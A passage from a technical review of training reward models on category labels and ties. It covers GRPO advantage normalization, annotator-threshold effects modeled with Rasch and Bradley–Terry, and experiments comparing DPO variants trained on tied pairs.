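| Four wrong at −3.0, two correct at 3.0, two correct at 3.1 | −1.00, 0.98, 1.02 | −3.03, 2.98, 3.08 |
| All correct: four at 3.0, four at 3.1 | −1.00, 1.00 | −0.05, 0.05 |
| All correct: seven at 3.0, one at 3.1 | −0.38, 2.65 | −0.01, 0.09 |

In the mixed group, the extra tenth of a point hardly matters. When all eight answers are correct, division turns the same tenth of a point into a difference of 2, the same as between right and wrong answers in the mixed group. In the last row, the favoured answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as the only correct answer out of eight would get if an automatic checker scored each answer 1 or 0.

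Such a checker gives every answer in an all-correct group the same reward, so the standard deviation is zero and the advantage is undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, removes these groups and samples new ones. A reward model almost never gives eight answers exactly the same score, so a filter that looks for equal rewards won't catch all-correct groups. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) studies a similar failure, in which an extra reward term can stop the filter from working. It also cites an earlier finding, from a method called Pref-GRPO, that normalization can turn tiny reward gaps into "illusory advantages".

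The rescaled differences may also be mostly noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that an answer's advantage has the correct sign when the judge makes random errors. If real quality within a group of eight correct answers varies by 0.1 and the judge's errors by 0.3, the advantage of an answer whose quality is one standard deviation from the mean has the correct sign about 64% of the time. Such errors have little effect without division, because the advantages are small, but division gives them as much effect as a judgement about correctness.

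Spurious features also matter more in these groups. When all the answers are correct, differences in correctness no longer dominate the score, so a small weight on length may determine which answers training favours. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows the same effect for a length score that developers deliberately add to the reward. The length score still has an influence when the answers barely differ on the task.

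Half-and-half labelling narrows the reward gaps within a class, but that alone doesn't solve this problem. If it shrinks every gap to a tenth of its size, the advantages in an all-correct group stay the same, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. Training on ties can still help by reducing the weight on length relative to quality, which can change which answers rank highest. To remove the signal altogether, a developer has to give all the answers in a class the same reward or change how the algorithm scales the advantages.

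### Experiments on small reward differences

The evidence that this rescaling causes trouble comes from related problems, not from reward models trained on category labels. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains language models to recommend items, with rewards based on the share of people who named each item. If only one of 40 people named an item, the group's rewards may differ very little, and dividing by their spread can give that item the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One training run diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, and dividing by the spread improved its results. The paper therefore describes the amplification as a worst case.

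When Song and colleagues trained their judge with GRPO and rewarded it for the size of the score gap between preferred and rejected responses, the spread of its scores kept growing until training collapsed. They attribute this partly to the reward, which kept rising with the gap even after the responses were in the right order, and partly to normalization within each group. A simpler reward, based only on whether a score was on the correct side of the other response's average, was stable and worked best overall.

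When wrong answers are penalized for length, the training signal between them doesn't fade as the difference in length becomes trivial. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) overstates this problem by arguing that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge. In the group of two used in its proof, the standard deviation is half the reward gap, so the advantages are always 1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes that with two answers, only the sign of the gap matters. With eight answers, the advantage can never exceed 2.65. Giving all wrong answers the same reward, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* proposes, is still a sound remedy because it removes the signal between them.

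Even without the division, subtracting the mean still gives some correct answers a negative advantage. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model called Metis-1.6, describes a reward of 1 for shorter correct solutions, 0.5 for longer correct ones and 0 for wrong ones. If half the correct solutions are short, the longer ones fall below the group's average when more than two thirds of the answers are correct. Training then makes these valid solutions less likely just because they are long. The team fixed this by replacing any negative advantage for a correct solution with zero.

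*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an AI judge trained to choose between two responses, with a smaller reward for accurate ratings. In 78% of groups, every sampled verdict chose the same response, so only the ratings could separate the verdicts. The developers subtracted the mean but left out the division, to avoid amplifying small differences in the ratings.

The best choice again depends on what the shared label means. If the answers are equally good, the ideal signal within a group of good answers is zero. If the label was too coarse, the differences between good answers are worth learning, and removing them would stop the language model from improving once all its answers are good. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tries to capture such differences by replacing a count of rubric points with a finer score. This reduced the share of tied pairs within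 groups by 2% to 58%, depending on the dataset and language model.

### How to find out for a given dataset

The most direct way to learn what a shared label means is to have annotators compare a sample of same-label pairs side by side. This also prevents differences in annotators' thresholds from affecting the result. At least two people should judge each pair independently, with the responses in random order and a tie button available. Agreement beyond chance then shows whether they see the same differences. The usual measure is kappa:

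$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_c$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

*Re-Search* (2026), a study of how language models develop research ideas, gives an example of such a check. People saw 498 pairs of ideas and chose the one closer to a hidden solution or declared a tie. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.83). Three AI judges had rated each idea from 1 to 10, and their average ratings matched the human majority in 91.2% of pairs. Most of the mismatches were pairs that people called a tie but the judges did not. So averaged scores can differ between responses that people consider equal. A developer would need to restrict the sample to ideas with the same label, which the study didn't do.

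For category labels, three results are possible:

| Result for same-label pairs | Likely explanation | What to do with the ties |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree that most pairs are ties | The responses are equal for the purpose | Train on them as half-and-half |
| Annotators usually pick a winner and agree on which | The scale was too coarse | Drop them, or collect direct comparisons |
| Annotators pick winners but agree at about the rate of chance | The difference is tiny, hidden or a matter of taste | Repeat the test with more time or expert help |

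Kappa can mislead when nearly every pair is a tie. If two annotators each call 90% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly between the two responses, they would agree on 81.5% of pairs by chance. Actual agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.19, even though both annotators judged most pairs equal. A developer should therefore look at the share of ties as well as kappa.

It also helps to ask annotators which response they would pick if they had to choose. With no ties, two annotators would agree 50% of the time by chance if they didn't favour either position. In a sample of 300 pairs, agreement above about 56% would be hard to explain by luck. If two annotators agree 75% of the time and are equally reliable, each picks the response that the group would favour about 85% of the time, so half-and-half labels would be badly wrong for those pairs.

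Annotators could still agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Checking whether they also agree on pairs of similar length would help rule this out. To find hidden differences, the developer can give a second group of annotators more time, a way to run the code or help from an AI system. If the second group agrees much more than the first, the first group probably missed some differences. The developer should run these checks separately for each category and type of prompt, because the results may differ between short refusals and long essays.

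## Do annotators draw the category boundaries in the same place?

Pairing a strict annotator's label with a lenient annotator's can create a preference between two equally good responses, as in the last section's example. It can also reverse a ranking that both annotators agree on.

Suppose two responses to the same prompt, A and B, have true qualities of 1 and 0. A lenient annotator calls any response above −1 good, and a strict one calls only responses above 2 good. If the lenient annotator labels B and the strict one labels A, B is marked good and A is marked bad, so the converted pair trains the reward model to score B higher. If either annotator labels both responses, they tie. With a single threshold, A and B can tie, but B can't rank above A, because A clears every threshold that B clears.

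Real annotators are less consistent than this. Suppose annotator $t$, with threshold $\tau_t$, calls response $i$ good with probability $\sigma(r_i - \tau_t)$. When the strict annotator labels A and the lenient one labels B, B now wins 88% of the pairs whose labels differ. The fitted gap is the true gap of 1 minus the threshold difference of 3, or −2, and more labels of the same kind only make this wrong estimate more certain. Assigning the annotators to A and B at random ranks A above B again, but with a gap of only 0.44. The ranking is therefore most likely to be wrong when the assignment is uneven, as in the earlier case of harsh annotators who label most of the long answers.

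### Why the threshold cancels within one annotator

The formula for a good label is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for people answering test questions. Under this model, the odds of a good label are $e^{r_i - \tau_t}$. If one annotator labels both $i$ and $j$, and the noise in the two labels is independent, then

$$\frac{P(i \text{ good},\ j \text{ bad})}{P(i \text{ bad},\ j \text{ good})} = \frac{e^{r_i - \tau_t}}{e^{r_j - \tau_t}} = e^{r_i - r_j}$$

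The threshold cancels out, leaving the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits this derivation to David Andrich (1978). The model has the same form as the earlier log-odds result, but each annotator can now have a different threshold, and the developer doesn't need to know any of them.

Differences in where annotators draw the category boundaries are the best argument for converting labels to pairs. If the lenient and strict annotators each label both responses many times, A gets a good label 57% of the time and B 43%. A classifier that ignores who gave each label would learn a gap of 0.60 between A and B. Pairing the responses using one annotator's labels at a time recovers the true gap of 1.

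The cancellation also works with more than two categories. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits summary ratings with a model in which each rater's severity lowers the log-odds of every step up the scale by the same amount. This is the adjacent-categories model with an extra term for the rater, and that term cancels when both labels come from the same person. Even if each rater had their own category boundaries, the boundaries would still cancel.

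However, the cancellation depends on dropping the ties. The next table shows what four annotators with different thresholds would teach a reward model about A and B:

| Annotator's threshold | How often the labels differ | Gap after dropping ties | Gap after splitting ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 32% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 32% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 6% | 1.00 | 0.06 |

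Splitting the ties makes the gap depend on the annotator's threshold again, because an annotator with a distant threshold produces mostly ties, and each tie pulls the gap towards zero. A developer who uses half-and-half labels to weaken spurious features therefore loses some of the protection against differing thresholds.

### The cost of needing a threshold in the right place

The table also shows a drawback of the cancellation, which is that some annotators rarely give A and B different labels. An annotator whose threshold lies midway between A and B does so about half the time, but one whose threshold is 4 does so only 6% of the time. Without noise, an annotator gives two responses different labels only if the threshold falls between them.

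Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, work out how much data this takes. In their model, $n$ items have hidden scores between 0 and 1, and each user has a hidden threshold. Users rate an item positively exactly when its score exceeds their threshold, so they all agree on the true order and never make mistakes. The first user splits the items into two bins, and each later user can split one of the existing bins. Items that share a bin remain unordered.

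The expected number of users needed to rank every item exactly is infinite, even with only two items. If thresholds are spread evenly and two scores differ by 0.01, it takes 100 users on average to find one whose threshold falls between them. Closer scores take more users, and random scores are extremely close often enough to make the overall average infinite.

The paper therefore asks how close a ranking can get. It measures error by adding up how far each item could be from its true position, in the worst case that the ratings allow. When the $m$ users far outnumber the items, the expected error is about

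$$\frac{2n^2}{m} \times \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{f_X(Y)}{f_Y(Y)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $f_X$ and $f_Y$ are the densities of scores and thresholds and $Y$ is a random threshold. The second factor is 1 when the two distributions match and larger when they don't. With 100 items and 10,000 users, matching distributions give an error of about 2, equivalent to one pair of neighbours in the wrong order. Keeping the error that low takes a number of users proportional to $n^2$, and each must give at least one rating. Sorting 100 items by direct comparison takes roughly 660 well-chosen comparisons.

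The second factor is larger when the scores and thresholds cover different ranges. If all the scores lie in the top quarter of the scale and the thresholds are spread over the whole scale, the factor is about 4. This could easily happen as a language model improves, because most of its responses will clear most annotators' thresholds. Each extra category adds a threshold, so a five-point scale needs about a quarter as many users as a two-point one.

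Villemaud and colleagues conclude that developers who want a fine-grained ranking should ask for comparisons, or at least make sure that annotators' thresholds vary. The second recommendation conflicts with the common practice of using detailed guidelines to train annotators to put the boundary in the same place, which makes their labels comparable. But if everyone used exactly the same threshold without error, two good responses would tie no matter how many people labelled them.

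These bounds are probably too pessimistic for reward models. They treat each item as unrelated to the others, but a network learns from features shared across thousands of prompts. Developers also seldom need a perfect ranking of 100 responses to one prompt. Noise makes close pairs harder to order, but it also lets an annotator with a distant threshold contribute a little information, as in the last row of the table.

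### A label as a comparison with an imaginary response

We can also see why the threshold cancels by treating each label as a comparison between a response and the annotator's threshold. A good label means the response was above the threshold, and a bad label means it was below. If A is above the threshold and B is below it, A should rank above B. If both are above it, the labels don't show which is better.

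In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) build a family of models called SCoRa on this idea. Each model treats a rating as a comparison with a fictitious item, and learns that item's score along with the scores of the real items. Ratings and direct comparisons then fit into a single loss, so a developer doesn't have to convert one into the other.

The researchers tested SCoRa on simulated data with 100 items and a fixed budget for ratings and comparisons. When every item counted equally and ratings and comparisons cost the same, a mixture did no better than comparisons alone. They then gave the best items much more weight, made a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, and used the ratings to decide which items to compare. In one such setting, with the largest budget, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 with either kind of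 data alone and over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave ratings and comparisons at least 10% of the budget each worked about equally well.

The explanation is that ratings show with little effort which items are good but can't separate the best ones, which all easily beat the same fictitious item. Within-class ties have the same problem, so the result supports collecting some direct comparisons among responses labelled good. The result doesn't address differences between strict and lenient annotators, because SCoRa learns one threshold for everyone. Giving each annotator a separate fictitious item would be a natural extension.

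### Correct rankings behind wrong labels

AI judges have thresholds too, and researchers can inspect the scores behind their labels. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined these scores for 14 open models that read both images and text. One test used 600 pairs, each combining the same request with a safe scene and an unsafe one. For example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second. It ranked them correctly but labelled both safe because neither probability reached 50%.

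This model scored the unsafe scene higher in 88.0% of the 600 pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. A developer who kept only the labels would see many ties between scenes that the model had scored in the right order.

The 48-point difference exaggerates the effect of the threshold, because ranking a pair is easier than getting two labels right. Random scores would rank 50% of pairs correctly but get both labels right for only 25%. Barrios and Barrios therefore compare the ranking rate with the accuracy of single labels, which was 69.8%, or 18.2 points lower. For the two models that ranked these scenes best, a better threshold would close only 32–45% of this gap. Most of the rest arises because the scores of safe and unsafe scenes overlap, so no single threshold can separate them.

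Some of the order held only within a single request. On another benchmark, which had three safe and three unsafe images for each request, the researchers set each request's threshold at the average score of its six images. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points more than the same method did when images were shuffled between requests. The best threshold therefore depended on the request, which is a reason to compare responses to the same prompt even when one judge gives all the labels. With an AI judge, a developer can also avoid many ties by saving the judge's probability for each label.

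### When annotators differ by more than a threshold

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted Rasch models to labels of hateful comments, with a severity term for each rater. All nine language models in the main comparison flagged comments more readily than the median human. Yet a scale built from the models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as one built from human ratings (rank correlation 0.916). One would expect both results if raters mostly agree on how to order the comments but differ in where they draw the line.

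However, reversing the order of the survey questions made most of the models stricter, four of them significantly. Their thresholds also depended on which group a comment targeted, and all nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity would predict. If the threshold changes between the two labels in a pair, it no longer cancels out when they are compared. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that human raters' severity can also drift over time. Pairs are therefore safest when one annotator labels both responses in the same session, with the same instructions.

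Raters can also differ in ways that a stricter or looser threshold doesn't explain. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd ratings of harm in AI-generated images, on a scale from 0 to 4, with trained raters' judgements. For East Asian raters as a group, an increase in score from 1 to 3 did not consistently raise the chance that trained raters had called the image unsafe. These raters may have understood harm differently from the people who wrote the guidelines. Pairing their labels would rightly preserve that disagreement, because pairing cancels only differences in strictness.

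### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to pair only responses labeled by the same annotator, as Bao and colleagues did. Developers have to plan for this when they collect the labels. If one person labels all five responses to a prompt, the developer gets up to ten usable pairs, but if five people label one response each, the developer gets none.

Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, recommend going further and using each label in only one pair, so that the pairs are statistically independent. They prove that this recovers the scores with close to the smallest possible error. A single random pairing discards some information, but in simulations, averaging the results over 50 random pairings matched or slightly beat using every pair at once.

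A second remedy is to fit the labels directly, with a separate threshold for each annotator. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, do this with a Rasch model to separate the quality of summaries from the severity of their raters. Like any direct fit, this keeps ties and information about absolute quality.

Fitting a separate threshold for each annotator can go wrong when each gives only a few labels. If every annotator labels only responses A and B, the best-fitting threshold for anyone whose two labels differ is halfway between the two scores, so each label seems to reflect only half the gap. The fit compensates by doubling the gap, so a true gap of 1 is estimated as 2, however many annotators take part. Training on pairs avoids this problem because it doesn't involve estimating thresholds. The bias shrinks as each annotator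 labels more responses, and pulling uncertain thresholds towards the average also helps.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies that kind of pulling to 1,394 people who scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It gives each person a baseline and a slope that convert a reward model's output into that person's scores. Compared with using one conversion for everybody, this cut the typical prediction error by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3, and most of the gain came from the baselines. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because rescaling one person's scores doesn't change their order. Because the correction came after training, it couldn't fix what the reward model had already learned from inconsistent labels.

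The third remedy is a set of calibration items that many annotators label. The hate-speech scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used rests on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. Calibration items should be borderline, because annotators all give an obviously bad response the same label, whatever their threshold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends repeated ratings of clear cases, but to measure how consistent attentive annotators are. Even with ideal borderline items whose scores are already known, 20 labels determine an annotator's threshold only to within about ±0.9. That is enough to distinguish the lenient annotator from the strict one, whose thresholds are 3 apart, but not to detect a difference of 0.5.

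### What overlapping labels would show

If no two annotators label the same response, a developer can't easily tell a strict annotator from one who received worse responses. Assigning responses randomly helps, but having annotators label some of the same responses lets the developer compare their strictness directly. When two annotators disagree about a response, its quality cancels out of the odds that the lenient one gave the good label, which are $e^{\tau_{\text{strict}} - \tau_{\text{lenient}}}$.

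Suppose two annotators label the same 200 responses and disagree on 65. If the first annotator gave the good label in 60 of those and the second in 5, their thresholds differ by $\log(60/5) \approx 2.5$. Pairs formed across these two annotators would be badly distorted, and the developer should use one of the three remedies. If the split is 33 to 32, they are about equally strict on average, and the disagreements come from noise or from different views of quality.

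The developer should then repeat the count for different kinds of response, such as short and long ones. If the first annotator is more lenient by about the same amount on both, a separate threshold for each person is enough to account for the difference. If the first is more lenient on long responses and the second on short ones, they disagree about whether longer responses are better, and adjusting their thresholds will not make their labels agree.

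## Does adding ties improve the trained model?

Since 2024 several teams have trained models on ties, and their results look contradictory. Chen and colleagues found that adding ties made models trained with ordinary DPO worse. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that reward models ordered held-out pairs slightly better when ties replaced a quarter or half of the strict pairs. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the teams labelled ties and what they measured.

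### Ties with a winner marked

In the 2024 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues trained language models to translate and to summarise. For translation, they used BLOOMZ-mt-7b to generate 32 translations of each sentence and scored each one against a human translation with BLEURT, an automatic measure. The best and worst translations formed a strict pair and the two with the closest scores formed a tie, so half the training pairs were ties.

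The dataset contained pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and every pair already had a recorded winner. The team trained a model on all the pairs with DPO, then, for each post, relabeled the pair with the smallest reward gap as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the data.

Ordinary DPO needs a winner, so each tie kept one, which in translation was the version with the slightly higher BLEURT score. DPO-RK and DPO-D, the two versions with a tie model, treated the same pairs as ties. The team trained each method with many values of $\beta$ and measured drift from the starting model by KL divergence, which is zero if the two models give every output the same probability. The table shows each method's best score and the smallest drift at which it reached that score:

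| Training | Chinese–English translation (BLEURT) | Drift | Summaries (win rate against human ones) | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, strict pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, ties with a winner marked | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| DPO-RK | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

(The table leaves out one run of DPO on strict pairs, which scored 67.7 by writing translations three times as long as the human ones.)

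In translation, adding ties lowered ordinary DPO's score by half a point, compared with a total gain from training of 5.5 points. The tie models avoided that loss and drifted less than half as far as DPO on strict pairs. The results for summaries are harder to interpret because, with 256 test summaries, each win rate is uncertain by five or six points either way. On French–English translation, the best scores of all four methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

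Ties reduce drift because the ideal reward gap for a true tie is zero. The ideal DPO model therefore keeps the two responses at the odds they had under the reference model, so each tie slightly limits how far the trained model drifts.

Chen and colleagues' French–English results don't support their suggestion that this anchoring can also prevent the runaway lengths seen in the excluded run. With $\beta = 1.2$, DPO-RK and ordinary DPO on strict pairs both had a small drift of 11.8, but DPO-RK's translations were 1.57 times as long as the human ones, while ordinary DPO's were about the right length. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the human translation, was 24.4 for DPO-RK and 38.8 for ordinary DPO.

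### What the ties did to the reward gaps

The team also measured reward gaps on Chinese–English translations outside the training data. These are the results for $\beta = 0.1$:

| Training | Average gap in strict pairs | Spread of gaps in ties (standard deviation) | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, strict pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 0.6 |
| DPO, ties with a winner marked | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
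| DPO-RK | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| DPO-D | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Without ties in training, the model often scored two nearly equal translations further apart than the average gap between a best and a worst translation. Adding ties with one translation marked as the winner shrank both kinds of gap by about the same factor, so the gaps within ties stayed about as large relative to the gaps in strict pairs. The tie models shrank the gaps within ties much more than those in strict pairs. The last column matters more than the size of the gaps for a developer who plans to rescale rewards within each group of answers, as GRPO does.

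Marking a winner in each tie may have caused the trouble with ordinary DPO. If the winner is chosen almost at random, the average effect is the same as with a target of 0.5, but each tie still pushes its two responses apart, and a flexible network can fit that noise. If the choice isn't random, training on the ties also passes on any bias in BLEURT. Thornley and colleagues' version of tie training avoids passing on this bias by assigning labels at random or including each pair in both orders.

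For summaries, the choice of winner in a tie seemed close to random. When Chen and colleagues reversed the winner in every tie, the win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the same $\beta$, DPO-RK reached 68.0% and DPO-D 68.8%.

Even that comparison doesn't show how much the ties themselves contributed, because DPO-RK's margin also makes it push strict pairs apart harder than ordinary DPO does. The 2024 experiments don't include a run with the margin but without the ties. The authors note that an existing version of DPO with a fixed offset is the same as DPO-RK on strict pairs, so such a run would need no new method.

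### Ties between correct solutions

The version of Chen and colleagues' paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds results on mathematics, which are closer to the case of category labels. The team used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that solved 70.9% of the test problems before preference training. The model wrote eight solutions to each training problem. If all eight were correct, the team drew two at random and called them a tie, as a developer would with two responses labelled "correct".

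The tie models solved more problems than models trained with ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues say this is because the tie models kept solving problems they could already solve. This fits the idea that ties act as an anchor, because a tie has no effect at the start of training and pulls its two solutions back together only after other pairs have begun to move them apart.

However, some of the benefit may have come from the easy problems that ties added to the training data. When all eight solutions to a problem are correct, they yield no strict pairs, so only ties can cover that problem. The team also added a translation test, in which two translations counted as tied if different quality measures ranked them differently. The models trained with ties did better on every measure, although disagreement between measures is weaker evidence of equality than two correct answers.

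*Beyond Pairs* (2026) uses the same problems to test GraphDPO, a method that leaves out ties. It compares every correct solution with every incorrect one and makes no comparisons within either group. The alternatives, PRO and LiPO, need a complete ranking, so they order equally correct solutions arbitrarily. GraphDPO solved 92.4% of the test problems, PRO 88.8% and LiPO 89.7%. The paper attributes the 3.6-point lead over PRO to two changes made together, leaving out ties and combining the comparisons differently, so the effect of leaving out ties alone could be smaller.

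The two projects agree that inventing a winner between two correct solutions is a bad idea. Neither shows whether training the model to treat the solutions as equal is better than not comparing them, because *Beyond Pairs* compares its method with forced rankings, not with a tie model.

### Ties with a target of 0.5

Liu, Pan and colleagues use the soft-label loss for graded comparisons, with a target of 0.5 for a tie. Their theory rests on the single assumption that labels are right on average, which they call "wisdom of the crowd". If 80% of people would prefer a response, its average label has to be 0.8, whatever grades the annotators can choose from. With only wins and losses, 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are 0. With a tie option, 60% could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. Both sets of labels average 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06.

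The two kinds of label lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but with limited data the less variable labels give a network less noise to fit. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can match random noise.

Category labels can easily break the assumption. One of the two "good" essays would win 80% of direct comparisons, but if every annotator labels both good, the average label is 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the theorem no longer applies. The authors recommend telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. That would help annotators who compare responses, but not those who sort them into categories one at a time.

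The team tested the theory with simulated annotators. A large reward model supplied the probability that each response would win, and the team drew labels from those probabilities, with or without a tie option. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. The tie option raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 80.2% for Llama and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma. It raised accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 0.3 points. With a hinge loss, the RewardBench gain for Llama was only 0.4 points.

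Adding ties also removed labelling errors, which makes it harder to tell how much the ties themselves helped. If the large model gives a response a 65% chance of winning, labelling without ties picks the wrong winner 35% of the time. The team's procedure with ties labels that pair a tie 70% of the time and otherwise picks the right winner. Dropping the tied pairs from training would have removed the same errors, so it might have produced much of the same improvement.

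A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs, so each added tie replaced a strict pair:

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
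| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

A one-quarter share of ties was the only one that raised all four scores, and it raised one of them by just 0.1 points. The RewardBench results went up and down without a clear pattern, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied by up to about 1.8 points.

More strikingly, accuracy barely fell when only 8,192 strict pairs remained. Either the ties taught the model much of what the strict pairs they replaced would have taught it, or most of those strict pairs were redundant. Training on the 8,192 strict pairs alone would show which explanation is right. It would also reflect the choice developers face, because a developer who drops ties doesn't get new strict pairs to replace them.

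The ties had a much larger effect on confidence. A model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 against the large model's probabilities. The models trained without ties did worse, with losses of 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, because their reward gaps were far too wide. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60.

This helps reconcile the results with those of Chen and colleagues. Narrower gaps don't change which response in a pair scores higher, so they don't reduce pairwise accuracy. But when DPO trains a language model, narrower gaps limit how far the model moves towards better outputs, which can make its writing worse.

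### Ties from language-model judges

Two other projects tested tie models on ordinary chat data. Guo and colleagues treated pairs with equal GPT-4 scores as ties. They report that TODO ordered test pairs better than DPO with both Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, on data like the training set and on other data. TODO also performed well when the training data had no ties, which suggests that part of its advantage comes from its margin on strict pairs rather than from the ties. The same doubt applies to DPO-RK.

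Liu, Ge and Zhu trained on data that their two language-model judges had checked for ties, and Rao–Kupper consistently beat Bradley–Terry. But neither judge labeled more than about 2% of the pairs as ties. If ties were about that rare in the training data, they can hardly explain a large difference on their own, and the margin may again be a cause.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) applies preference training outside language models, using comparisons to train networks that predict what will happen next in simple games. In its main tests, a program picks the prediction closer to the truth, so a tie means that two predictions have exactly the same error. The effect of these ties is a poor guide to the effect of ties between answers that merely share a label.

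The table sets the language-model studies side by side, along with the hotel experiment of Moya and colleagues:

| Study | Source of ties | Label given to ties | Added or replacing strict pairs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Closest quality scores or smallest reward gap | A marked winner, or a tie | Added (translation), reclassified (summaries) | Quality of outputs, drift |
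| Chen and colleagues, 2025, mathematics | Two correct solutions | A tie | Added | Problems solved |
| *Beyond Pairs* | Equal correctness | None (no comparison) | Neither | Problems solved |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues | A reward model's probabilities | Target of 0.5 | Replacing | Accuracy on strict pairs |
| Guo and colleagues | Equal GPT-4 scores | A tie | Set at 0–30% of pairs | Accuracy on test pairs, general benchmarks |
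| Liu, Ge and Zhu | Two language-model judges | A tie | Relabelled existing pairs | Performance after fine-tuning |
| Moya and colleagues | Nearly equal computed value | Random winner | Added | Accuracy when spurious features change |

The 2024 experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. Their results are better evidence about how each kind of label affects training than about how much a developer would gain from adding ties today.

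### What accuracy on strict pairs can't show

Several of these studies evaluate a reward model by how often it scores the preferred response higher in held-out strict pairs. None of these pairs contains two responses with the same label, so the test can't detect an unwanted score gap between two good responses. The two invented reward models near the start both had perfect accuracy, although one gave two responses with the same label scores that differed by 7.

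The worse model can also score higher on the test. Suppose that 20% of a benchmark's pairs are really equal, but annotators had to choose and picked the longer response 70% of the time. On the other 80%, two reward models are both right 95% of the time. The first model prefers the longer of two equal responses, so it matches the annotators on 70% of the equal pairs and scores 90% overall. The second has learned from ties to ignore length, so it guesses on the equal pairs, matches the annotators on half of them, and scores 86%. Training on ties has improved the second model, but it scores 4 points lower.

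Public preference data contains pairs like this. Liu, Ge and Zhu give an example from a dataset published by Anthropic, in which someone asks for help with a running routine and both replies ask what kind of running or program the person wants. The dataset marks one reply as the winner, but the average gap between their scores across ten reward models was 0.003. A tiny average gap doesn't prove that two replies are equally good, though. Another of their examples has an average gap of zero, yet it pairs a list of themes in *Oliver Twist* with a rambling answer about homelessness.

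RewardBench counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response scores strictly higher. A model that gave identical scores to two equally good responses would therefore fail every such pair, while a model that guessed would pass half of them.

Chen and colleagues' results show that the choice of test can change which model looks better. They used each model's reward gaps to sort held-out translations into wins and ties under the Rao–Kupper model. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO trained on strict pairs alone classified 87.1% of the strict pairs correctly but only 33.1% of the ties. DPO-RK classified 74.5% of the strict pairs and 71.7% of the ties correctly, so it was nearly 13 points less accurate on strict pairs but 13 points more accurate on both kinds together.

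Tests that include ties, such as the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2*, avoid this problem for answers known to be equally correct. For ordinary category labels, someone first has to find out which same-label pairs are really equal.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained on human labels of individual responses. A direct test would collect several responses to each of a few thousand prompts and have one annotator label all the responses to a given prompt as bad, acceptable or good. Other people would then compare a sample of the same-label pairs side by side.

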